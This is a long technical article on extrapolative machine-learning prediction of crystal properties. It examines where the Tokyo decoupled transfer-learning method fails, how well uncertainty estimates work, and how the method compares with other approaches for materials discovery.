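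The multi-task method also needs an old task that suits the new one. For molecules, the researchers normally continued training on a dataset of organic molecules. When they switched to inorganic crystals, errors on extreme values rose by 20.3%, and the method became worse than standard fine-tuning. When they used surfaces from the Open Catalyst data instead, the errors rose by 17.8%, and the method was still slightly better than standard fine-tuning.

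Others have tried related compromises on interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the energies and forces of groups of atoms. *Fine-tuning foundation models of materials interatomic potentials with frozen transfer learning* (2025) describes fixing some layers of the MACE-MP models and training the rest. The reasoning is that the earlier layers hold general knowledge, so a small dataset only has to adjust the later ones. Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues write in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) that there is still little systematic guidance on when and how to fine-tune such networks.

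Pretraining can also interfere with learning a new task. *Exploring Transfer Learning for Materials Property Prediction*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned MACE-MP-0, a fairly small network pretrained on DFT energies, to predict mechanical and electronic properties. The pretrained network consistently did better than the same network with random starting weights, but "negative transfer", where something learned for the old task hurts performance on the new one, could limit the gains. Regularisation, which constrains training to discourage overfitting, could improve the results.

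Keeping a network fixed wouldn't solve that problem, because the regressor can use only the information that pretraining left in the features. The 37% loss on ordinary molecules shows how serious this limitation can be. The Tokyo method showed no such loss on the layered compounds or the alloys, so the Open Catalyst features evidently contained most of the information needed to predict their formation energies.

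## Where does the method fail, and can a user tell in advance?

In the unseen-host test, errors were larger for two groups of layered compounds, those with yttrium oxide layers and those with graphite. Sugiura and Mizoguchi explain both cases by distinguishing continuous from discontinuous extrapolation.

Continuous extrapolation extends a known trend. The new material may have a more extreme energy, a new combination of elements from familiar chemical families, or a new arrangement of familiar building blocks, but the same physics applies. Discontinuous extrapolation jumps to an element, a type of bonding or an electronic structure that the training data barely cover. For example, a model trained on layered compounds with sodium and potassium between the layers would extrapolate continuously to rubidium, which is in the same column of the periodic table. Going from layers of charged ions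 to layers of uncharged carbon would be discontinuous.

### Yttrium and lithium

Predictions for compounds with Y₂O₂ layers were poor, even though yttrium is one of the 55 elements in the surfaces used for pretraining. Sugiura and Mizoguchi's explanation is that the regression model had almost no examples of how yttrium affects formation energy. The layered-compound dataset contains very few yttrium compounds, and the unseen-host test removed those with Y₂O₂ layers from the training data.

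Lithium does not appear in the pretraining data, but the method predicted the many lithium compounds in the layered dataset well. The researchers say the same of beryllium, magnesium, barium, francium, radium, fluorine, bromine and iodine, though they give no separate errors for any of these elements.

The numbers differ because of how the group built the dataset. Lithium is almost certainly one of the 48 inserted elements, so it appears with all 188 hosts. Holding out a fifth of the hosts still leaves about 150 lithium compounds for training. Yttrium is part of a host, so holding out that host removes all of its compounds at once.

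Pretraining on an element is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions, which were accurate for lithium without it and poor for yttrium despite it. A lack of training examples may have caused the yttrium errors, but the unfamiliar host in the Y₂O₂ compounds could also explain them. The preprint doesn't report a direct test, such as removing all but a few lithium compounds from the training data to see whether the lithium errors grew.

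### Graphite

Sugiura and Mizoguchi attribute the graphite errors to graphite's electrons rather than to a shortage of carbon in the data. Carbon is common in both the pretraining data and the layered dataset, which includes many carbides. In most of the other hosts, electrons have moved from one element to another, leaving charged ions. Graphite's atoms are uncharged, and some of its electrons spread over the whole carbon sheet. The researchers call it the only neutral host in the dataset. They add that electrons spread out in this way are rare in stable bulk materials, so a larger general database might not help much.

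This is plausible, but graphite is unusual in other ways. According to the formulas Kawaguchi and colleagues list, it is the only host type made of a single element. Its compounds have six or eight host atoms for each inserted atom, while the others have three or four. The method averages its features over all the atoms, so the inserted atom contributes a seventh or a ninth of the average in a graphite compound, compared with a quarter or a fifth elsewhere. This may make the vectors for lithium in graphite and potassium in graphite too similar for the regression model to separate well. The researchers did not test which of these differences matters.

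The graphite errors matter in practice because lithium in graphite is a standard battery electrode, and batteries are among the uses suggested for the method.

### How bad were the failures?

The preprint marks the yttrium and graphite compounds on a plot without giving their errors, but the overall score limits how large these can be. Graphite accounts for 5 × 48 = 240 compounds, and the test set has roughly 1,800. If all 240 were in the test set and every other prediction was perfect, the RMSE on the graphite compounds would be

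0.099 / √(240 / 1,800) ≈ 0.27 eV per atom

The true figure must be lower, because the other predictions were not perfect. There are fewer yttrium compounds, possibly only 48, so their RMSE could have been higher, up to about 0.6.

Both limits are below the method's error of 0.881 on the extreme alloys, a result that Sugiura and Mizoguchi count as a success. The labels "continuous" and "discontinuous" are therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. Either label could mislead a user who needs energies accurate to 0.1 eV per atom.

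### Rules for choosing training data

Sugiura and Mizoguchi draw four rules from these cases:

1. Make sure the training data for the target property cover the elements of interest. Pretraining doesn't replace them.
2. Expect pretraining on a different property to supply knowledge of structure more than of energy.
3. Check whether the new material has the same kind of electronic structure as the training materials. Going from ionic to neutral layers, or from localised to spread-out electrons, is a warning sign.
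4. Add examples where they are missing. For a rare element, this means varied compounds containing it. For a common element with rare bonding, it means compounds with that bonding.

The fourth rule would turn a discontinuous case into a continuous one. The preprint's introduction states that adding such examples "substantially improves extrapolation", but the preprint reports no experiment that adds them. The best support comes from Zhao and Li's work on a different model, where adding two hydrogen compounds to the training data removed most of the error on the other hydrogen compounds. More data of the usual kind is not a substitute, since larger training sets had little effect or made predictions worse on the hardest tests by Li and colleagues.

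The researchers also expect difficulty with properties that don't follow from a single perfect crystal. Examples are the strength of a material made of many small grains, the speed at which ions move through a battery material, and any property that depends on defects.

### Can users identify the limits in advance?

Users can only partly tell in advance where the method will fail, although Europa Press reports that the work revealed practical limits that researchers can identify before trusting a model. Anyone can count the yttrium compounds in a training set, and a chemist would know that graphite is unusual. But Sugiura and Mizoguchi drew their distinction after seeing which predictions had gone wrong, and they give no measure for sorting new materials into the two classes. They don't say how many examples of an element are enough, or how different the bonding has to be.

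Without such a measure, someone could easily call a prediction continuous just because it succeeded. For example, many of the high-energy alloys probably have distorted structures that were rare in the 2018 data, so someone could reasonably have called them discontinuous beforehand.

Counting elements would also raise many false alarms, because models often do well on an element absent from their training data. Li and colleagues found this in most of their tests.

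The preprint lists uncertainty estimates as future work. Several kinds already exist, and most would be easy to add to the method.

### Distance from the training data

The simplest warning sign is that a candidate's feature vector is far from those of the training materials. Distance to the nearest one is a start, but a single nearby example is weak support. A kernel density estimate also takes account of how many training materials are close:

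density(**x**) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖**x** − **x**ᵢ‖² / h²)

Here n is the number of training materials, and h sets how near a material must be to count as close. The formula leaves out a constant that does not affect comparisons. Suppose three training materials have the values 0, 1 and 2 for a single feature, and h = 1. The density is then 0.58 at x = 1 and about 0.00004 at x = 5.

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of distance measure on several types of model and materials dataset. Predictions tended to have large errors for materials far from the training data, and the models' uncertainty estimates were also unreliable there. So a user should check a material's distance from the training data before relying on an error bar.

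The user also needs a density cutoff. Schultz and colleagues count a region as outside the model's domain if the model's error there, relative to the spread of the property, is worse than a naive model's. They then find the density that best separates regions inside the domain from those outside it. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applied the procedure to 33 properties and built it into the published models, which label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain. The standard is lenient, since a region passes even if the model is only slightly better there than a naive one.

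Distance only reflects differences that the features capture. If two crystals have similar vectors but very different electronic structures, the density will look normal and the prediction may still be wrong.

### Disagreement between models

The method already averages four SVR models, so a user could check how much their predictions differ without training more models. Wide disagreement would be a good reason to doubt the averaged prediction.

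Agreement among the four models is less informative than disagreement. Any two of them share two-thirds of their training materials, and all four use the same features. Far from the training data, each SVR model returns to a constant, and the four constants are probably similar. For an alloy with a true energy of 3 eV per atom, the models might predict 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, which agree closely but are all almost 3 eV per atom too low.

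Comparing SVR with ridge regression would avoid this problem, because ridge regression doesn't return to a constant. In the earlier example with the true relationship y = x, wide-kernel SVR and ridge regression nearly agree just outside the training data but are far apart at x = 10. Such a gap shows that at least one prediction is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained both kinds of model but did not report whether disagreement between the models predicted the errors.

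Neural networks can provide a similar signal. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025) gave SchNet several output layers on top of one shared network, which takes much less computation than training several networks. On datasets including OC20, the outputs often, but not always, disagreed more on kinds of molecules and materials that were absent from the training data.

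Tan and colleagues measured how well such warnings work on unfamiliar materials, using 12 networks and three uncertainty estimates. "Dropout" repeats each prediction 50 times with some of the network's units randomly switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary. In the "evidential" approach, the network outputs a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The third estimate combines the two. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error, averaged over the networks. A value of 1 means more uncertain predictions always had larger errors, and 0 means no relationship.

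| Property | Dropout | Evidential | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Energy to peel off a layer | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Most of these correlations are weak. The correlation for formation energy is 0.22. If uncertainty and error follow a roughly normal relationship, the more uncertain of two predictions would have the larger error about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best correlation in the table, 0.61, this rises to only about 72%.

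Networks with low uncertainty could also make large errors. On the hardest superconductor tests, iComFormer had the lowest combined uncertainty but an average error of 130 degrees. ALIGNN's uncertainty was hundreds of times higher, yet its error was 61 degrees. These networks were trained end to end, so the Tokyo method might do better or worse.

### Gaussian-process variance

Gaussian-process regression uses similarities to training materials, as SVR does, but gives each prediction an error bar. Ignoring noise in the data, the variance (the square of the error bar) is

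σ²(**x**) = σ₀² (1 − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**)

where **k** lists the candidate's similarities to the training materials, K holds the training materials' similarities to each other, and σ₀ is the error bar the model would give with no training data. With a single training material, this becomes σ₀²(1 − s²), where s is the similarity. A candidate with s = 0.9 has an error bar of 0.44σ₀, and one with s = 0.1 has an error bar of 0.995σ₀.

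The error bar grows with distance from the training data, but it never exceeds σ₀. If σ₀ were close to the 2018 alloys' standard deviation of 0.313 eV per atom, any very unfamiliar alloy would get an error bar of about 0.3. The most extreme 2021 alloy, at 4.416 eV per atom, is at least nine such error bars from the training average. A user can therefore tell from the error bar that a candidate is unfamiliar, but the actual error may be much larger than the error bar suggests.

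### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into intervals with a stated chance of containing the true value. A simple version works like this:

1. Set aside 19 materials that the model has not trained on, and predict them.
2. Sort the 19 errors by size, ignoring their signs, and take the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 0.25 eV per atom.
3. For a new material, report the prediction plus or minus 0.25.

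If the new material comes from the same population as the 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds for any model, however poor, because a poor model gets wide intervals.

The argument fails if the new material comes from a different population, because its error may then be much more likely to rank 19th or 20th. Suppose a user of the Tokyo method set 90% intervals from errors like those on the in-range alloys, where the RMSE was 0.151. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals would be about ±0.25. On the out-of-range alloys, where the RMSE was 0.881, the same intervals would contain the true value only about 22% of the time.

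Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, report results for 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel. They used a version of the method in which the interval width varies from one steel to another.

| Held out from training | Intervals containing the true value | Average width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole steel grades | 83.1% | 357 |
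| Whole steel families | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

The intervals for new data sources were only 9% wider than those for random records, so their width gave almost no warning that most would not contain the measured value. These data are laboratory measurements, which can vary between sources in ways that values calculated with consistent DFT settings don't. The results for new grades and families are therefore probably a better guide to how the Tokyo method would perform.

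A change of population doesn't always do this much damage. Volkov and colleagues point out that the intervals would remain correct for any material if the model's error were the same size everywhere. In their simulations with ridge regression, 90% intervals contained 54% of the true values on average for two unseen groups, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. Some new groups were much harder to predict than others, and a user couldn't tell which ones from the intervals.

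One remedy is to give more weight to past errors on materials that resemble the new ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) does this for small molecules and gets more reliable intervals than standard weighting methods. It gives no interval for some molecules because the existing data offer too little support. This remedy would not work for graphite if no past example resembles it.

### A check for a new candidate

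A user of the Tokyo method could combine these warnings, though nobody has tested this combination and the cutoffs below are only starting points. For example, the candidate might be lithium in graphite, with no graphite compounds in the training data.

1. **Count the elements.** Find how many training compounds contain each element. Lithium and carbon both pass. If an element appears in fewer than about ten, run DFT on a few more compounds containing it and retrain.
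2. **Compare the bonding.** Look for training materials with the same kind of bonding. Lithium in graphite fails here, because none has uncharged carbon sheets.
3. **Measure the distance.** For each training compound, find the distance to the nearest one with a different host. Flag the candidate if its own nearest distance is larger than 95% of these.
4. **Compare the predictions.** Look at the spread of the four SVR models and the gap between SVR and ridge regression. Flag the candidate if either is larger than the error the user can accept.
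5. **Set an interval from unfamiliar hosts.** Hold out whole hosts, one group at a time, and use the errors on them to set a 90% interval. Errors on random compounds would make it too narrow.
6. **Calculate a sample.** Before screening thousands of similar candidates, run DFT on ten chosen at random. If the intervals were sound, four or more of the ten true values would fall outside them only about 1% of the time. A user who finds that many misses should add the ten results to the training data, retrain, and test again on ten new candidates.

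## How does it compare with other ways of predicting beyond the data?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi did not compare their method with other groups' main methods for predicting beyond the data. For formation energy, the strongest of these is probably a universal interatomic potential, a network trained on millions of DFT calculations. For other properties, the best choice depends on the kind of data available and on whether the new materials have unfamiliar structures or extreme values.

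### Practising extrapolation during training

Kohei Noda of the chemicals company JSR and colleagues at Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics train a model on artificial extrapolation problems made from the data they already have. Noda, Wakiuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn*, call this extrapolative episodic training. Each problem, or episode, works like this:

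1. Pick a target material from one family, such as a class of polymers.
2. Pick a few dozen materials with known values, some or all of them from other families. These form the support set.
3. Use a neural network to turn every material into a feature vector.
4. Fit a kernel ridge regression to the support set and use it to predict the target.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on the target.

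Leaving out the constant term, the prediction in step 4 is

f(**x**, S) = **k**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**y**

Here **k** contains the similarities between the target's features and those of the support materials, K contains the similarities among the support materials, and **y** contains the support materials' property values. As in ridge regression, λ penalises large weights.

A made-up example shows why this changes what the network learns. Suppose three families of compounds have bond lengths of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 ångströms and energies of −2, −1 and 0 eV. A network could fit all three by learning either a separate label for each family or bond length. Ordinary training does not favour either. In an episode with the first two families as the support set, regression on the labels predicts their average energy, −1.5 eV, for the third. Regression on bond length extends the linear trend and correctly predicts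 0 eV, so episodic training favours learning bond length.

Noda and colleagues use a regression step similar to the one in the Tokyo method, but they train the features and the regression together. Their method, like multi-task fine-tuning, is evidence that joint training doesn't have to prevent extrapolation.

In one test, the researchers predicted the band gaps of 1,345 perovskites that contain an organic ion, one of three metals and one of four halogens. They held out every compound with both germanium and fluorine, and then every compound with both lead and iodine. The first group of compounds has unusually high band gaps and the second has unusually low ones. The table gives RMSE in eV, averaged over 30 runs.

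| Model | Germanium and fluorine held out | Lead and iodine held out |
|---|---|---|
| GNN with a neural output | 0.427 | 0.213 |
| GNN with a linear output | 0.361 | 0.207 |
| Best earlier extrapolation method | 0.336 | 0.214 |
| Episodic training | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| GNN trained on all kinds of compound | 0.244 | 0.168 |

Episodic training gave an error 17% lower than that of the better ordinary network in one test and 7% lower in the other. This closed about half of the gap between the ordinary network and the network trained on all kinds of compound in the first test, and about a third in the second.

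The two ordinary networks are also relevant to the Tokyo study because they differ only in their output layers. The linear output did better in both tests, which somewhat supports the idea that a simple final step helps. But the difference was only 3% for lead and iodine, and the neural output's results for germanium and fluorine varied widely between runs.

The researchers also used simulated properties of about 69,000 polymers in 20 classes, holding out one class at a time. A network trained episodically predicted most classes better than an ordinary network and was never significantly worse. Episodic training barely improved predictions of specific heat for three classes, including polyimides, for reasons the researchers could not determine. According to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *AI That Masters Predictions Beyond Existing Data* (2025), the published version covers more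 than 40 tasks. In almost all of them, episodic training extrapolated better than conventional models, but not as well as a model trained on the full range.

The method may help more once a few examples of the new family are available. For the specific heat of two polymer classes, fine-tuning on at most 500 examples matched a network whose training data included more than 1,000 examples of the same class.

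The method requires data that can be divided into meaningful families. The layered compounds would suit it well, because each host is a natural family. The alloys would be harder to divide. The method also has to keep the support set in memory when it makes predictions, and the matrix calculation takes a lot of computing when that set is large.

### Predicting from differences

Instead of predicting a new material's property directly, a model can start from a known material and predict the effect of the difference between the two. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, applied this "transductive" approach to extreme property values. The known material is called the anchor, and the prediction is

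y = f(**x** − **x**ₐ) · g(**x**ₐ)

where **x** describes the new material and **x**ₐ the anchor. Two neural networks, f and g, each output a vector, and the dot multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose the true relationship is y = 10x and the training materials have x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the highest training value is 40. The networks could learn f = (1, difference) and g = (10 × anchor, 10). For a new material at x = 5, with the material at x = 3 as its anchor, the difference is 2 and the prediction is

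1 × 30 + 2 × 10 = 50

This is correct and above the training range. In training, the model has used 3 as an anchor to predict the material at 4, and it has learned from differences of 2, between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, so only the combination of this anchor with this difference is new. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to turn extrapolation into a new combination of familiar parts, which is possible only under certain conditions.

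To choose an anchor, the method looks for a training material that differs from the new one in much the way that two training materials differ from each other. The anchor can be chemically very different from the new material. For the uranium compound B₄ReU, the model chose BiHoPd, because the training set contained a similar pair, B₄ReTh and BiDyPd. Thorium and uranium are close together in the periodic table, as are dysprosium and holmium.

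Segal and colleagues tested 12 properties of solids and four of molecules. For each property, they held out the 5% of materials with the highest values. They measured recall, the share of these materials that a model identified as extreme. The table shows some of the results.

| Property | Recall, transductive method | Recall, best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (Materials Project) | 50% | 31% |
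| Shear modulus (Materials Project) | 8% | 0.3% |
| Measured band gap | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Yield strength of steel | 0% | 0% |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule in water | 78% | 6% |
| Solubility of a molecule in water | 27% | 36% |

The paper reports that recall improved threefold for solids and 2.5-fold for molecules, which matches the ratios of the average scores. For solids, average recall rose from 6% for the strongest competitor to 18%, so the method still missed more than four-fifths of the extreme materials. For molecules, it rose from 11% to 28%, but the whole gain comes from one property, the energy of dissolving in water. Without that property, the transductive method averages 11% and its strongest competitor 13%.

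The gain doesn't seem to come from predicting higher values for everything, because the method's top picks among the solids were also correct about twice as often as the other models' picks. But for materials inside the training range, its errors were 1.2 to 3 times those of CrabNet, a neural network that uses chemical composition, on all 12 properties of solids. The Tokyo method, by contrast, had lower errors than its own baseline both inside and outside the range.

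The theory behind the method covers unfamiliar inputs, but Segal and colleagues say its guarantees may not fully apply to extreme outputs. For six of the solid properties, they reported the best extreme-value error from a search over model settings, which favours their method somewhat, though they found the settings made little difference. Their models for solids use only the chemical formula, so they would give diamond and graphite the same prediction.

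Their results also count against the claim that simple regressors extrapolate naturally. Ridge regression on hand-designed features had larger errors than CrabNet on extreme values for all 12 properties of solids. For resistance to compression in the Materials Project data, its average error was 151 gigapascals, compared with 58 for CrabNet. Like the poor results from Matminer-SVR on the alloys, this suggests that a simple regressor extrapolates well only if its features are good.

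*Towards Extrapolation in Deep Material Property Regression* also replaces direct prediction, but with a search for the property value that best matches a material. The search did better than existing methods on the paper's seven extreme-value tests.

### Quantum-chemical descriptors

Many useful properties have to be measured in a laboratory, and the datasets often contain fewer than 500 materials. Hajime Shimakawa, Akiko Kumada and Masahiro Sato, also at the University of Tokyo, published a method for such cases in January 2024. The University of Tokyo's *未踏材料の創出に向けて外挿可能な物性予測モデルを開発*, a Japanese press release, describes how it works. A quantum-chemistry program first calculates physical quantities for each molecule. A linear model then combines these with yes-or-no facts about the molecule's chemical features. In simplified form:

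y = b + Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ + Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼcⱼqᵢ

Each q is a calculated quantity, and each c is 1 if the molecule has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The products cq, called interaction terms, let the effect of a quantity differ between kinds of molecule. For example, suppose a property rises by 10 for each unit of q in most molecules, but by 25 in alcohols. The model can represent this as 10q + 15cq, where c is 1 for alcohols. If the training alcohols have q between 0 and 4, the model can extend the steeper line to an alcohol with q = 6.

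The linear formula can predict property values beyond the training range. The calculated quantities help with new structures, because the program can compute them for any molecule. Shimakawa and colleagues tested several models on 12 sets of laboratory measurements, each covering 100 to 12,000 organic compounds. The model with interaction terms did best in the tests of both new structures and extreme values.

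Sugiura and Mizoguchi cite the study by Shimakawa and colleagues, but object that models with physically meaningful features usually need new features for each problem. The objection is only partly fair, because the approach in that study worked across 12 datasets, though all of them contained organic compounds.

A bigger obstacle for crystals is the time it takes to compute the features. Someone who has already run a DFT calculation on a new crystal can get its formation energy directly, so a model would save no time. The approach makes more sense for properties that a standard calculation doesn't provide, such as those measured in a laboratory. The Tokyo method needs only the crystal structure and a quick pass through three networks.

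### Universal interatomic potentials

A universal interatomic potential predicts the total energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, for most of the periodic table. Subtracting the energies of the pure elements gives the formation energy, so the user needs no training data. A program can also use the forces to move the atoms towards lower energy before calculating the formation energy, as DFT does.

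These models largely avoid the extrapolation problem by training on far more of the possible structures. According to the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, which ranks models for predicting crystal stability, most of the leading ones trained on about 6.6 million materials and 113 million structures. Many of those structures are distorted versions of the materials with high energies. A strained alloy whose atoms have few close neighbours is therefore less likely to be unusual in this training data than it was among the 2,261 alloys from 2018.

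Developers trained several of the leaderboard's designs on both a small and a large dataset, and the two versions of each design have almost the same number of weights. Their mean absolute errors (MAE), in eV per atom, show the effect of the extra data.

| Design | Trained on 146,000 materials | Trained on 6.6 million materials |
|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3+DeNS | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| eSEN-30M | 0.033 | 0.018 |
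| MACE-SOYO | 0.041 | 0.020 |

The larger dataset reduced the error by 38% to 51%. The best designs now differ by much less. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that PET-OAM-XL was ranked first in February 2026, but by late November it was eighth. The leader was then DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, added on 31 October, with an MAE of 0.017, compared with 0.019 for PET-OAM-XL. eSEN-30M had already reached 0.018 in March 2025. The ranking also counts how well models predict atomic positions and heat conduction, so a model can move up without predicting energies more accurately.

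In the benchmark's original ranking, every universal potential did better than ALIGNN and CGCNN, so beating a fine-tuned CGCNN is a low standard for a new method of predicting formation energy in 2026.

The Tokyo method's MAE on the new alloys was 0.143 eV per atom, more than eight times the leader's score, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Matbench Discovery measures energy above the hull, which is how far a compound's energy lies above the most stable mixture of competing phases. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that an error in formation energy produces an equal error in this quantity, because the benchmark takes the energies of the competing phases from DFT. So the measure is not the problem. The difficulty is that the leaderboard contains few extreme materials. For eSEN-30M trained on the larger dataset, the RMSE is 0.067 and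 R² is 0.866, which means that the standard deviation of the true values is about

0.067 / √(1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.18 eV per atom

The 68% figure comes from alloys that all have formation energies above 1.575 eV per atom. They lie at least that far above the hull, because the pure elements, which have a formation energy of zero, are always among the competing options. A good leaderboard score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on alloys like these. Universal potentials have an advantage on such alloys because of their training data, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how large that advantage is.

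### Properties other than energy

Energies and forces are enough to calculate some other properties. For example, a user can calculate a crystal's resistance to compression by squeezing it slightly in the model and seeing how much its energy rises. But most universal potentials do not represent electrons separately, so they can't directly provide a band gap or a Fermi energy. They also can't directly predict a measured property that depends on how the sample was made.

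A researcher can combine a universal potential with the approach used in Tokyo by freezing the potential and training a separate model on its features to predict properties the potential wasn't trained on. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* tested this on 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project. With XGBoost as the final model, features from ORB-v3 and UMA-S predicted band gaps with RMSEs of 0.50 and 0.46 eV, and resistance to compression with errors of 17 and 16 gigapascals. Features from both potentials also predicted magnetic properties better than features based only on composition did.

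The best layer to take features from depended on the property. Early layers were enough to predict formation energy and density, but band gap needed deeper ones. In ORB-v3, the R² for band gap rose by 0.20 between the initial features and the best layer. Anyone updating the Tokyo method with a newer network should therefore compare layers for each property, using only the training data.

Freezing worked less well for predicting stability. The RMSEs for energy above the hull were 0.103 and 0.090 eV per atom, too large to separate stable compounds reliably from slightly unstable ones. ORB-v3's own energy predictions have an RMSE of 0.078 eV per atom on Matbench Discovery. The two tests use different materials, but there is little reason to train a second model for a quantity the potential already predicts.

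The study mainly used a random split. Keeping related compounds on the same side of the split reduced the scores by at most 0.04, so near-copies don't explain the results. XGBoost is poor at continuing a trend beyond its training data, so the study doesn't show how well these features would predict extreme values. SVR or ridge regression on the same features would be a closer test of the Tokyo idea.

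### Choosing between the methods

The five approaches need different data and address different kinds of extrapolation.

| Approach | Data needed for a new task | Extrapolation addressed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo method | Crystal structures with known values (2,261 alloys in the main test) | New structures and extreme values | 68% lower RMSE than fine-tuned CGCNN on extreme alloys |
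| Episodic training | Materials that divide into families (about 1,200 perovskites or at least 950 polymers in the tests) | Mainly new families | Better than ordinary models in almost all of more than 40 tasks |
| Transductive method | Formulas or molecular descriptors with known values (about 300 to 14,000) | Extreme values | Average recall of 18% against 6% for solids, and 28% against 11% for molecules |
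| Quantum-chemical descriptors | Measurements (100 to 12,000) and a calculation for each molecule | New structures and extreme values | Best model in both kinds of test on 12 sets of measurements |
| Universal potentials | None for energies | Avoids much of it by covering more structures in training | MAE of 0.017 eV per atom on a test with few extreme materials |

No published study appears to have compared the Tokyo method with any of the other four on the same data. A search of preprints found no later work citing it as of early December 2026. Its preprint had been public for more than nine months by then, but the journal version was less than two weeks old.

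The published error figures can't replace a direct comparison of the methods, because the studies use different materials, properties and baselines. The metrics also differ, so a 68% reduction in RMSE can't be compared with a threefold increase in recall.

A fair comparison with universal potentials on the 2018-to-2021 alloy test would require retraining a potential without the test alloys. Most universal potentials were trained on Materials Project structures, probably including many of the alloys added by 2021, so they could do well partly because their training data already contained the answers.

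The layered compounds are mostly hypothetical, so they would probably overlap less. But their DFT energies include a correction for the weak attraction between layers. The potentials' training data mostly lack this correction, so even a perfect potential would disagree with the reference values. A researcher could recalculate a sample of the compounds with matching DFT settings, or fine-tune the potential on the layered training set.

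The other comparisons would be easier, because the methods can share parts. Replacing SVR with the transductive model while keeping the three frozen networks would show whether predicting from differences works better than SVR on the same features. Episodic training could start from one of the same pretrained networks and use the layered hosts as its families. Sugiura and Mizoguchi suggest adding physical quantities such as ionic radii and oxidation states to the features, which would make their method more like that of Shimakawa and colleagues.

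## Can it help to find new materials?

Decoupled transfer learning could help researchers choose which candidate materials are worth a full calculation, but no published study appears to have used it for that yet.

### The steps of a search

A computer-aided search for a new material usually goes like this:

1. Propose candidates. A researcher might swap elements in a known crystal, or use a generative model such as MatterGen, which produces crystal structures to match a requested property.
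2. Predict the property of each candidate with a fast model, and discard the unpromising ones.
3. Run DFT calculations on the rest.
4. Synthesise the few that still look good.
5. Measure their properties in a laboratory.

Some laboratories have begun to automate the later steps too. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) describes A-Lab, where robots make the materials and AI agents help decide what to try next.

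The Tokyo method belongs in step 2. The later steps take far more work per candidate, so even an imperfect filter can save a lot of effort. The filter can pass a poor candidate (a false positive), which wastes a DFT calculation, or reject a good one (a false negative), which researchers may never look at again.

### What the 68% means for a search

Sugiura and Mizoguchi write that their improvement "directly translates to reduced false negative rates". The alloy test doesn't support this, because the 68% figure comes from highly unstable alloys. None of them is a good candidate in a search for stable alloys, so a model that predicts far too low an energy for one produces a false positive rather than a false negative.

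The Tokyo method can still help researchers avoid false positives, because its predictions don't need to be accurate to rule out very bad candidates. Suppose an alloy has a true formation energy of 2.5 eV per atom. CGCNN's typical error on these alloys is 2.778. If its prediction is too low by that much, the alloy appears to have an energy of −0.28 and looks promising. The Tokyo method's typical error is 0.881. If its prediction is too low by that much, the alloy appears to have an energy of 1.62, and the researcher can safely discard it.

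The layered compounds are more relevant to false negatives, because the test on extreme values included very stable compounds, with formation energies of −1.7 eV per atom or less.

### Energy above the hull

A compound has to compete with other compounds of the same elements as well as with the elements themselves. Suppose elements A and B form a known stable compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 eV per atom. A chemist proposes a new compound, A₃B, with a formation energy of −0.4. It could split up as follows:

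A₃B → 2A + AB

Two of the four atoms end up in pure A, with a formation energy of zero, and two end up in AB. The average for the mixture is

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−1.0)) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom

The mixture's energy is 0.1 eV per atom lower than that of A₃B, so A₃B is 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, the line that joins the lowest-energy phases on a plot of formation energy against composition. A₃B therefore tends to split up, even though its formation energy is negative. If its formation energy were −0.6 eV per atom instead, it would be more stable than the mixture and would count as a new stable compound.

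A model that can't predict very low energies would make the filter reject some stable compounds. Suppose a stable compound has a true formation energy of −2.5 eV per atom and the best competing mixture has −2.3. A model that can't predict below −1.7, the lowest energy in its training data, would place the compound at least 0.6 above the hull, and the filter would reject it. A model that extrapolates but overestimates the energy by 0.2, about the Tokyo method's typical error on extreme layered compounds, would place it at the edge of stability.

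To find the energy above the hull for a layered compound, a researcher would also need energies for its competitors, calculated with the same DFT settings. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead provide the intercalation energy, which is the energy change when an atom enters the empty host:

E(intercalation) = E(compound) − E(inserted element) − E(empty host)

The researchers warn that a negative value does not show that the reaction will happen, because the empty host often doesn't exist as a material. But they suggest that ion exchange might work if the value is lower than that of a compound chemists have already reported. Ion exchange replaces the inserted atoms in an existing compound and leaves its layers in place.

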